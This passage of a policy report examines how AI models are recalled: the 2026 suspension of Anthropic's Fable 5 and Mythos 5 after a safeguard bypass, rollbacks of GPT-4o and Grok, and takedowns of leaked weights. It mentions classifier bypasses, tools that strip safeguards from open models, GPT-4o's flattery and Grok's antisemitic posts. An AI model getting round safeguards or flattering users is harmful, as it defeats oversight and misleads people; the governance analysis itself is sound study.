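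If one person extracts the model's weights from a device, they can put the file online. The model is then effectively open-weight, and people can use copies of it even if the maker removes it from nearly every device. This matters most for harms that need only one skilled user.

#### Weights that expire or need approved hardware

Some researchers have tried to make a model's weights useless to anyone without permission. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020), Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava train a model with a secret key stored in an approved chip. Anyone can copy the weights, but the model's accuracy collapses on a chip without the key. They tested this on small image-recognition models, which is far from showing that it would work for a large language model.

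*OML* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format in which people could download a model but would need the owner's cryptographic approval for each use. The owner could then recall the model by refusing further approvals. The version that the researchers could build for current models adds hidden fingerprints instead of requiring approval. The fingerprints help the owner prove that someone is using the model without permission, so they support penalties after the fact.

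A third proposal is to control the chips. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest that advanced AI chips could carry a secure module and need a licence that the authorities renew regularly. If a data centre refused to remove a recalled model, a government could let the licence lapse. The owner could then not use the chip for anything, like a driver whose state refuses to register an unrepaired car. Chips sold without the module would be unaffected, and replacing them would take years.

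A skilled person who has the device may be able to defeat any of these protections. In October 2025 academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which defeated the secure areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attack required physical access to the machine, so it threatens a cloud company with guarded buildings much less than a maker whose customers keep the hardware at home. Hobbyists have also broken the copy protection on many games and films. Makers can repair some weaknesses with updates, but someone who has already extracted the weights no longer needs the protected version.

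### Devices and countries out of reach

A device may be offline because its owner has poor coverage, because it sits unused, or because a factory or army keeps it off the internet for security. Only devices in the last group are likely to be running the model heavily. Businesses also often turn off automatic updates so that they can test new versions first, and a maker might reach these businesses faster through their technical staff.

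Some owners disconnect on purpose. They had little reason to in the Autopilot recall, and at most 1.2% of cars still lacked the update after two years. That figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would block an update that deleted an AI model they liked. Thousands of Verizon customers were still using a phone that might catch fire, which suggests that some people would go to considerable trouble to keep such a model.

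National borders limit governments more than makers. A maker can disable a product anywhere it connects. In 2022, for example, Russian soldiers stole farm machines from a Ukrainian dealer, and the machines ended up in Chechnya, where they would not start because someone had locked them remotely. But a government has to persuade the maker, and a foreign company may refuse, as DeepSeek initially did in Italy. The government can then remove the app from its national stores or block the company's servers. If the model runs on the device, blocking the servers could be counterproductive, because it would also block an update that disabled the model. But if the model had to check its licence with those servers, blocking them would stop it from running.

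### Misuse of the disabling mechanism

The power to switch off millions of devices is dangerous in itself. In July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers, because the company that sold them did not own the rights. Amazon refunded the buyers and its chief executive later apologised, but it had shown that a maker could take back something people thought they owned. A government could use the same power to remove a model because it answered political questions too freely.

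Criminals and spies could also take control of a recall mechanism. In 2020 hackers inserted malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. If hospitals relied on an on-device model, an attacker who could send a false recall order might disable it in every hospital at once.

Such a failure can also happen by accident. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff still had to repair many of the machines by hand.

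Makers can reduce these risks by requiring several people to approve a shutdown, keeping a public record of every order and sending updates to a small group of devices first. Updating in stages slows down a genuine recall, however. If a maker waits a day to see whether the first 1% of devices still work, the dangerous model keeps running on the other 99%. That delay is reasonable for a model that gives poor medical advice but much harder to justify for one that is helping someone attack a power grid.

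## Withdrawals of hosted AI models

The best-documented withdrawal of hosted models happened in June 2026, when Anthropic shut off its two most powerful models three days after launching them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend software against attack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

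On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned officials that it had found a way round the safeguards. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not withdraw them, and that afternoon the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

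| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take them down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
| 12 June, 9:26 pm | Amazon announces that its cloud customers are losing access |
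| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering one user's test messages |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. The research company Forrester argues in *Total Recall* that Anthropic could have blocked only foreign users if it had already verified its customers' citizenship. It would also have needed the companies reselling its models to do the same.

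#### Speed and completeness

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The last answer arrived just before 9:58 pm, which was 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. The next attempt returned an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This test shows only when one user lost access, but Axios also reported that access ended at about 10 pm. By comparison, Tesla's Autopilot update took 110 days to reach 90% of the recalled cars.

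Anthropic also had to end access through other companies. It asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) puts Amazon's announcement 36 minutes after the notice on Anthropic's status page, which IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces. GitHub suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot coding assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026). Amazon had originally reported the problem, so its quick cooperation is weak evidence of how a partner that disagreed with a recall would behave.

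The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Export controls normally cover technology sent abroad or given to a foreigner, but users of a hosted model never receive its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's likely argument strained and mentions a lawsuit that a legal-technology company filed on 23 June. Anthropic still complied within hours, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, whereas Canadian gun owners could keep their guns while a court considered the ban. A government dealing with one large company can get a complete shutdown even when its legal position is weak.

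The suspension removed access to the model, but Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so it could bring the model back on 1 July. This also means nobody has tested whether a provider would destroy a valuable model when told to.

#### The dispute over the danger

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep the public from using the same abilities, so a way around them was a reasonable concern. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

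An official later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon, according to S&P Global (2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials were recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass. It argued that this standard would halt almost all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

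Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. If those tests are right, the shutdown did not take the reported ability away from anyone, because all three models stayed online. But the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had extracted, and officials may have worried more about what someone else would extract next. One official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

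#### How the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's tests, could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore restricts misuse of the abilities Fable 5 has beyond Opus 4.8, but the ability that prompted the order is still available.

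Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use it again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Officials could approve named organisations one by one, but could not do the same for the general public.

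Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. It was working on Amazon's cloud service the same day, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

### What customers did during the suspension

Programmers on the code-sharing website GitHub propose changes as "pull requests", which someone accepts or rejects. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to the request naming the model involved. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used these lines to follow 297 developers who tried Fable 5 in its first three days.

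| Period | Share of pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 available, June | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| Fable 5 available again, 2–15 July | 26.9% |

The 0.9% doesn't necessarily mean that anyone still had access. Hua points out that a pull request can contain code from an earlier session, so Fable 5 may have helped write these changes before the shutdown. During the suspension, 74.6% of the pull requests named Opus 4.8, the model the error message recommended.

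Most of these developers' work did not return to Fable 5 straight away. Fable 5's 26.9% share of the July pull requests exaggerates the loss, because another third credited Claude without naming a model, and most of those came from one person. Excluding that third, Fable 5's share was about 41%. Anthropic had also limited how much of their weekly allowance subscribers could use on Fable 5, and some users complained that the model had got worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

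Losing Fable 5 had no clear effect on how much work the developers finished. The share of pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3. Each developer opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the launch.

Acceptance is an insensitive measure, because more than 90% of pull requests were accepted anyway and developers usually approved their own. The conditions were also unusually easy, since the developers had used Fable 5 for only three days and Opus 4.8 scored only about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. According to Forrester, many businesses had tested Fable 5 but most had not yet built it into their products. Losing a model after two years of use, with no good substitute, could be very different.

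A sudden shutdown could also overload the substitute model. According to the log on IsDown (2026), Anthropic recorded higher error rates on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm on 12 June, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. The timing may be a coincidence, because Anthropic gave no cause in the log and Opus 4.8 had similar problems on other days that week.

### Rollbacks and partial withdrawals

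OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 took longer than the Fable 5 shutdown, but users never lost the service. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The update made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily, and many users posted examples over the weekend.

Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI moved gradually to keep the service stable. Unlike a shutdown, which only requires refusing requests, a rollback requires getting the old version running on enough machines to serve everyone.

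The faulty version was live for about four days. The rollback took only one of them, and most of the delay came from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Noticing and deciding also caused most of the delay with Fable 5, if one counts from Amazon's warning on the evening of 11 June, about a day before the shutdown.

Elon Musk's company xAI acted faster in July 2025, after a change to its chatbot Grok's instructions led Grok to post antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company switched off Grok's public replies about 16 hours after the change. Because the fault was in the instructions, xAI could correct it without retraining the model.

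Restricting a feature in one product can leave it available in another. In January 2026, X blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, about two weeks after a wave of such images appeared. Reporters found that the separate Grok app would still produce them. A provider that counted only requests on X would have thought the withdrawal was complete.

#### Blocking one country

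OpenAI blocked ChatGPT by location in Italy at the end of March 2023, about a day after an order from the country's privacy regulator, and restored access four weeks later. People could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "VPN" in Italy rose significantly during the ban on ChatGPT and then returned to their earlier level. The increase suggests that many people wanted to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, though it doesn't show how many did. A VPN would not have restored access in a worldwide shutdown like Anthropic's.

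Italians who did not use a VPN had alternatives to ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working, as did Claude and Google's Bard (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*). Even so, some Italian programmers complained online, only four months after ChatGPT's launch, that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine.

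### What survives a complete shutdown

Shutting down a model stops it from producing new output, but people keep the output they already have. If a hacker had used Fable 5 on 11 June to find a flaw in a bank's software, the description of the flaw would have been just as useful on 13 June.

The provider can't delete such answers, but it may be able to tell from its records who has them. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. On the day of the shutdown, those records would have covered the whole time since the model's public release. A provider in that position could search them for dangerous answers and warn the owners of any vulnerable software. If a model had been in use for a year, the same 30-day limit would leave answers from the first 11 months untraceable.

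**Models trained on the outputs.** In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has its own weights, so withdrawing the original only stops the developer from collecting more answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese company MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its data-collecting traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Three days of public access might therefore be enough to pass on some of a model's abilities, though probably far from all of them.

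**Stolen weights.** Anyone who stole the weights before the shutdown would still have a working model, possibly a more dangerous one than the public version. Fable 5's classifiers were separate systems that ran alongside the model, so someone with only the weights would not have had to get past them. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers some protection, but people can often remove that protection by retraining the model.

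**Private deployments.** Some customers run a provider's model on machines that the provider can't reach. Google sells a version of Gemini that organisations can run in their own buildings without an internet connection, and in 2024 Microsoft set up GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies. To withdraw the model, the provider would have to ask these customers to switch it off or send someone to do it. There are probably few such installations, and the provider knows who has them, but they are likely to belong to governments and large companies that would be hard to overrule.

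**Rival models.** Competitors may offer similar abilities before a recall ends. On 12 July, a month after the order, Willison (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as clearly in the same class as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Moonshot also released Kimi K3 in July, which Forkast calls the first open-weight model to reach the frontier, although it lagged at hacking. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 offline permanently, the general public would have been without a model of that level for only about a month.

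### Why dependence makes a recall harder

Anthropic's customers could do without a three-day-old model. A simple calculation shows how much harder it could be to justify recalling one that people have come to depend on. Suppose a model would cause $100 million of harm a day if officials' fears about it are correct, and nothing if they are wrong. Shutting it down is worthwhile when the probability that they are correct, multiplied by $100 million, exceeds the daily cost of the shutdown:

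Probability needed = daily cost of the shutdown ÷ daily harm if the fears are correct

| Situation (invented) | Daily cost of the shutdown | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Just after launch | $1 million | 1% |
| Two years later, no substitute | $50 million | 50% |
| Two years later, with a substitute for 90% of uses | $5 million | 5% |

The same evidence could therefore justify a recall in the first week but not in the second year. A model that could cause a catastrophe would be worth shutting down even if the probability of harm were much lower. But people often disagree about that probability, and those who would lose most from a shutdown have a reason to argue that it is low.

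In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the dispute. Agencies that had already built Claude into their work, such as the Defense Department, got up to six months to phase it out. Four months later the same administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down a new model. The February order was not a response to a dangerous fault, so the comparison isn't exact, but the phase-out period gives an idea of how much time a dependent customer may need.

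The disruption extends to people who have never dealt with the provider, because a software company may have a contract to supply its own customers with a service that relies on the model. Forrester warns that businesses often don't know which models their suppliers use, and that switching can require redesign because models behave differently. A government order might excuse a provider that breaks its contracts, but it is less clear that a voluntary recall would, which gives the provider a reason to wait for an order.

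Critical users will also ask for exemptions, and they may have a strong case. The sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 weakened the cyber defences of allied countries, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The security experts sent their request to the government within two days. If a hospital or power company relied on a recalled model, officials might have to let it keep using the model for months, and every exemption leaves a working service that someone could misuse or steal.

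Providers also have financial reasons to restore a model quickly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the suspension, and Bove suggests that open conflict with the government could have endangered the sale. Anthropic later warned investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could recur and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In this case, the financial pressure pushed Anthropic towards a repair that officials would accept. If a provider had to decide for itself whether its model was safe to restore, the same pressure could lead it to accept a weaker repair. Users can also press for a model's return, as they did when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o.

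Providers and customers can make a recall less disruptive by preparing for it. Forrester recommends that businesses list every process that depends on a particular model, test a substitute and write software that can switch between providers. A provider could keep an older model running with enough spare capacity to take over, as Opus 4.8 did. But if the danger came from a training method that a company had used for all its recent models, the company might have to withdraw them together, and its customers would need a competitor with enough spare computing power to serve them all.

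## Withdrawals of downloadable model weights

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours because the copies in use ran on machines it or its partners controlled. Developers and websites have removed downloadable models almost as fast, but in each case other people still had working copies.

| Model and date | What came down | Known downloads before removal | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
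| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | Hugging Face's copy | over 1,400 | A copy on the Internet Archive |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | 403 GitHub repositories | unknown | The leaked weights, through file sharing |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft's pages | unknown | Re-uploads and a commercial service |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Runway's page | over 6 million in a month | Re-uploads and hundreds of derivatives |
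| VibeVoice 7B, September 2025 | Microsoft's page | unknown | Re-uploads and a compressed version |
| Gemma, October 2025 | Access through one Google website | over 150 million by May 2025, all versions | The weights and Google's API |
| Mage-Flow, mid-2026 | Microsoft's page | unknown | Re-uploads |

### Models that Microsoft published and then deleted

Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. They had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and GitHub. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had also put it online. After the withdrawal, OctoAI still invited readers of its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*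 to try the model, so people could use it without finding a copy of the weights.

In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Microsoft deleted the largest version on 4 September, nine days after releasing the weights. A user published a backup of the code and weights the same day, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), a page on PyPI, the main website for Python software. Microsoft explained on 5 September that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

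The withdrawal was partial even on Microsoft's own pages. The company removed the code for generating speech, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), but its Hugging Face collection, also titled *VibeVoice*, still offered the weights of a smaller version in 2026. Someone has also compressed the deleted version, so it is now easier to run than when Microsoft withdrew it. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* lists its peak memory use as about 13 GB, which a good gaming computer can supply.

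Some people copy models before anyone suggests withdrawing them. The user who maintains the VibeVoice copy also runs a Hugging Face account called *backups*, which lists 15 models. One is a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model.

The latest case is Mage-Flow, an image generator that Microsoft released on 22 July 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). The model is no longer on Microsoft's Hugging Face page. *Mage-Flow*, uploaded by a user called M-vdBerg, is an unmodified copy saved around 30 July, and Comfy Org's *Mage-Flow* contains the files repackaged for a popular image-making program. M-vdBerg gives no reason for the removal, which may have been unrelated to safety.

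Microsoft had little legal power to get these copies back. It had released VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence and WizardLM-2 under the Apache licence, both of which let anyone pass the files on. The Apache licence states that its copyright permission is irrevocable. M-vdBerg promises to delete the Mage-Flow copy if a rights holder asks, so a request might be enough to remove some copies. A developer that wants a stronger right to recall a model has to include it in the licence before release.

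### The LLaMA leak

Meta had a legal basis for action over LLaMA, the language model it announced in February 2023, because it gave the weights only to researchers it approved individually. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people were soon sharing them through many torrents, according to CyberScoop. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete.

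On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about one repository, or project page (Meta, 2023). Because the repository had more than 100 copies and Meta said that most or all of them infringed its rights, GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories.

The number overstates how effective the action was. The original repository contained a script for downloading LLaMA from elsewhere, so GitHub's removal left the weights themselves in place. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June that the model was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Josh Hawley's Senate office.

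The leak also weakened controls on models derived from LLaMA. The researchers who built the chatbot Vicuna from LLaMA complied with Meta's licence by publishing only the difference between their weights and Meta's. This was supposed to limit Vicuna to approved researchers, but anyone with the leaked weights could add the difference to them and reconstruct Vicuna. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for general download.

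### GPT-4chan and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, published a model he had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board. He had let it post about 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but the company at first kept the model online for researchers. It disabled the tool that let visitors try the model in a browser, then required users to request access, and finally removed the files. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reported that people had downloaded them more than 1,400 times.

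Users argued about the dangers of Kilcher's model on the model's own page, in a thread that KCramer opened under the title *Decision to Post*. When one user complained that the files would no longer load, another replied with a link to a copy on the Internet Archive. Someone else pointed out that people could still train their own version, since Kilcher had started from a model that was free to download.

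The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway published in 2022, affected far more people. Its training data included images of child sexual abuse. Campaigners asked Hugging Face and the model-sharing site Civitai why they hosted it, and in late August 2024 found that the official page was gone, they wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The campaigners thought their questions had prompted the removal. Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

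Civitai kept the model and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. A community copy was on Hugging Face by 7 September, about nine days after the removal. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* listing later showed 2.36 million downloads for that copy. The site normally shows downloads over the past month, so the copy was getting about 39% as many monthly downloads as the original had.

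This is the best available figure for the effect of a developer deleting a popular model's official page, but it is hard to interpret. Some of the missing 61% may reflect people who gave up. Others probably used Civitai or another copy, such as ZXC172's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, and many downloads may have come from automated programs that stopped working when the address changed. The model was also two years old, so its use would probably have declined anyway.

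### Gemma and the limits of closing a website

On 31 October 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation against her. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool, according to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), and the weights remained on Hugging Face.

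Senator Blackburn's office repeated her demand that companies shut models down until they can control them. Google could not have shut Gemma down, because by May 2025 people had downloaded Gemma models more than 150 million times and published over 70,000 variants. Removing Gemma from AI Studio did take away the easiest way for the public to ask it about a senator, which may prevent much of the harm from a model that invents accusations.

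### Withdrawn datasets

Research datasets were shared as files before large AI models were. In 2019 Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, surveillance video of more than 2,000 people on its campus. Critics had objected that most of these people never agreed to take part.

Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found in 2021 that both datasets were still available as copies and derived versions, and that researchers were still using them in published papers. These researchers could be identified by the names on their papers. But Microsoft had explained the deletion by saying that the employee who ran the site had left, which gave researchers no reason to stop using the data. The datasets were withdrawn without a recall, and a clear notice might have persuaded many of these researchers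 to switch.

LAION, the German non-profit whose data Runway had used, did more to reach existing users. Its LAION-5B dataset lists more than 5 billion links to online images. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that hundreds of the images showed child sexual abuse, and LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links and gave people a way to find and delete the same entries in their own copies. ABC News reports that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

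LAION had two advantages that a developer recalling weights would lack. Holders could comply without losing anything useful, because the cleaned list was almost identical to the old one. The dataset also contained links to images, so an image deleted from its original website became unavailable through every copy of the list. Models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already learned from the images, so neither advantage applied to them.

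### DeepNude

DeepNude was an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its anonymous maker withdrew it in June 2019, a day after a critical news report, and predicted that some copies would still circulate. Copies did circulate, and GitHub had to remove re-uploads of the code within weeks. The maker also helped someone else continue the app by selling the software to an anonymous buyer for $30,000 that July.

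In 2020 the security company Sensity reported on a network of Telegram channels where a bot, apparently based on DeepNude, made fake nude images of women on request. People had publicly shared such images of more than 100,000 women. The bot's users needed neither a copy of the app nor a powerful computer. A single person or group with a copy of a withdrawn model can therefore restore access for people who couldn't run it themselves, by offering it as a service.

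That service was also easier to disrupt than a private copy, because Telegram could block the bot, police could look for its operators, and payment companies could refuse to serve them. If a recall drove a model out of ordinary use and into a few such services, the authorities would at least have fewer targets.

### How weights spread, and what the counts miss

Download counts can greatly overstate how many people have a model's weights. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or more than seven million a day, according to news.baeke.info (2026). But only 5,156 users had liked it, one for every 300,000 downloads. Most of the downloads must come from software that fetches the file again each time it starts on a new machine.

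The 25 most downloaded models and the 25 most liked share only one model. None of the 25 most downloaded dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022. A regulator that used downloads to decide which models were widespread would see mostly old components of other software and might overlook a new model that many people were trying.

Download counts can also be far too low. M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow on Hugging Face shows no downloads because the site does not track them for that page. Meta's figures for LLaMA never included torrent downloads.

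Modified copies spread the weights further, often under other names. Most American releases with more than 100 billion parameters started from Chinese models, according to news.baeke.info, so a recall of one Chinese model could affect many American products. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

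Most people get model weights from a few websites, which makes a recall easier in one respect. The main one is Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. Its decisions determine which models people find in an ordinary search.

### What a hub can remove

A hub can delete a model's page, suspend the account that uploaded it, and stop running the model for visitors. It can also require people to request access, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan. Exact copies on the same site are fairly easy to find by their digital fingerprints. Hugging Face stores identical pieces of data only once, so the owner of the backups account says its copies shouldn't take up extra space.

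Fingerprints don't help a hub find altered copies of a model. If the uploader doesn't name the original, the hub has to test the copy or rely on complaints.

The hub also has no control over files that people have already saved. Programs that use Hugging Face normally keep a local copy of any model they have loaded. After GPT-4chan was removed, one user's program reported that it could not find the files online or in local storage. A user who had loaded the model earlier could have kept using it without noticing the removal.

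**Deciding what to delete.** In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader had advertised the derivative for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same person still offered another version without safeguards, and that other users offered similar ones. Hugging Face forbids models designed for unauthorised access to computers, but a model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for that. The company did not explain why it had removed one and left the others.

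Even if every uncensored copy of GLM-5.3 were deleted, anyone with the right hardware could make a new one as long as the original was online. A free program called Heretic can remove a model's safeguards automatically. A hub that wanted to stop these derivatives would have to remove the original too, which would also prevent people from making harmless derivatives.

In October 2022, soon after Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power, asked Hugging Face to take the model down. In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face said it did not know what the two firms had agreed, marked the model's ownership as disputed and asked both to explain themselves publicly. Stability AI later dropped the request. In an emergency, a hub would need to know in advance whose request was sufficient for it to withdraw a model.

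In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced that it would ban models that imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before deleting them. Its users organised on Discord and copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The advance notice gave people time to save the models, though it would be good practice when retiring a hosted model. Hubs would do better to agree on a removal privately and carry it out at the same time.

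### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have ordered companies to destroy AI models, usually because of how the company obtained its training data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this several times:

- In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had to delete face-recognition models that it had developed with users' pictures.
- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms that it had built with data collected illegally from children.
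- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete its customers' images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

These orders are easier to enforce than a recall of public weights. The FTC knew who had the models. It could require a sworn statement that they had been deleted, question employees and seek large fines if the statement was false. Current and former employees can also report a company that secretly keeps a copy. Even so, the public evidence of deletion is mostly the company's word. The companies had also used these models only in-house, so the orders don't show whether a regulator could retrieve weights that the public had downloaded.

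Even when regulators know which company is responsible, it can refuse an order they have no practical way to enforce. In October 2022 the French privacy regulator fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to delete data about people in France. The following year it added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. Clearview had no office in France and argued that European law did not apply to it.

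A US court order normally binds only the parties to the case, their employees and agents, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It generally would not cover an unknown person who downloaded a model and has no connection with its developer. A government could pass a law that applied to everyone, as governments did with guns, but it would still have to find the people who broke it.

Hubs could supply downloaders' account names and internet addresses, and the authorities could then pursue them one by one. The American record industry similarly took legal action against about 35,000 people for file sharing between 2003 and 2008, then gave up the strategy while file sharing continued. A few prosecutions might frighten many holders of a dangerous model, but only if they thought they could be prosecuted too.

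### Businesses, hobbyists and hostile holders

A completion rate for weights would combine at least three groups whose members would respond very differently.

Businesses are the easiest users to reach. A company like OctoAI advertises which models it runs, has a bank account and can lose customers. Auditors can check a bank's or hospital's software, and insurers can refuse to cover a recalled model. Businesses also have a lot to lose and usually want a working tool more than specific weights. The main obstacle is that many don't know which models their suppliers use.

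Governments that run open models may be less willing than private companies to comply with a recall. Hugging Face (2026) notes that these models let public institutions use domestic hardware and depend less on foreign suppliers. A government that complied with a recall from another country would give up the independence it had chosen the model for.

Hobbyists are numerous and mostly invisible. Some would delete a model if asked, as M-vdBerg offers to do, and an amnesty might reassure those afraid to admit they had it. Others regard removal as censorship. In the GPT-4chan thread, one user was glad to have got the model running before "the arbiters of morality pruned it", and the person who had copied it to the Internet Archive said the model should be allowed. People like this have a disproportionate effect because they supply everyone else.

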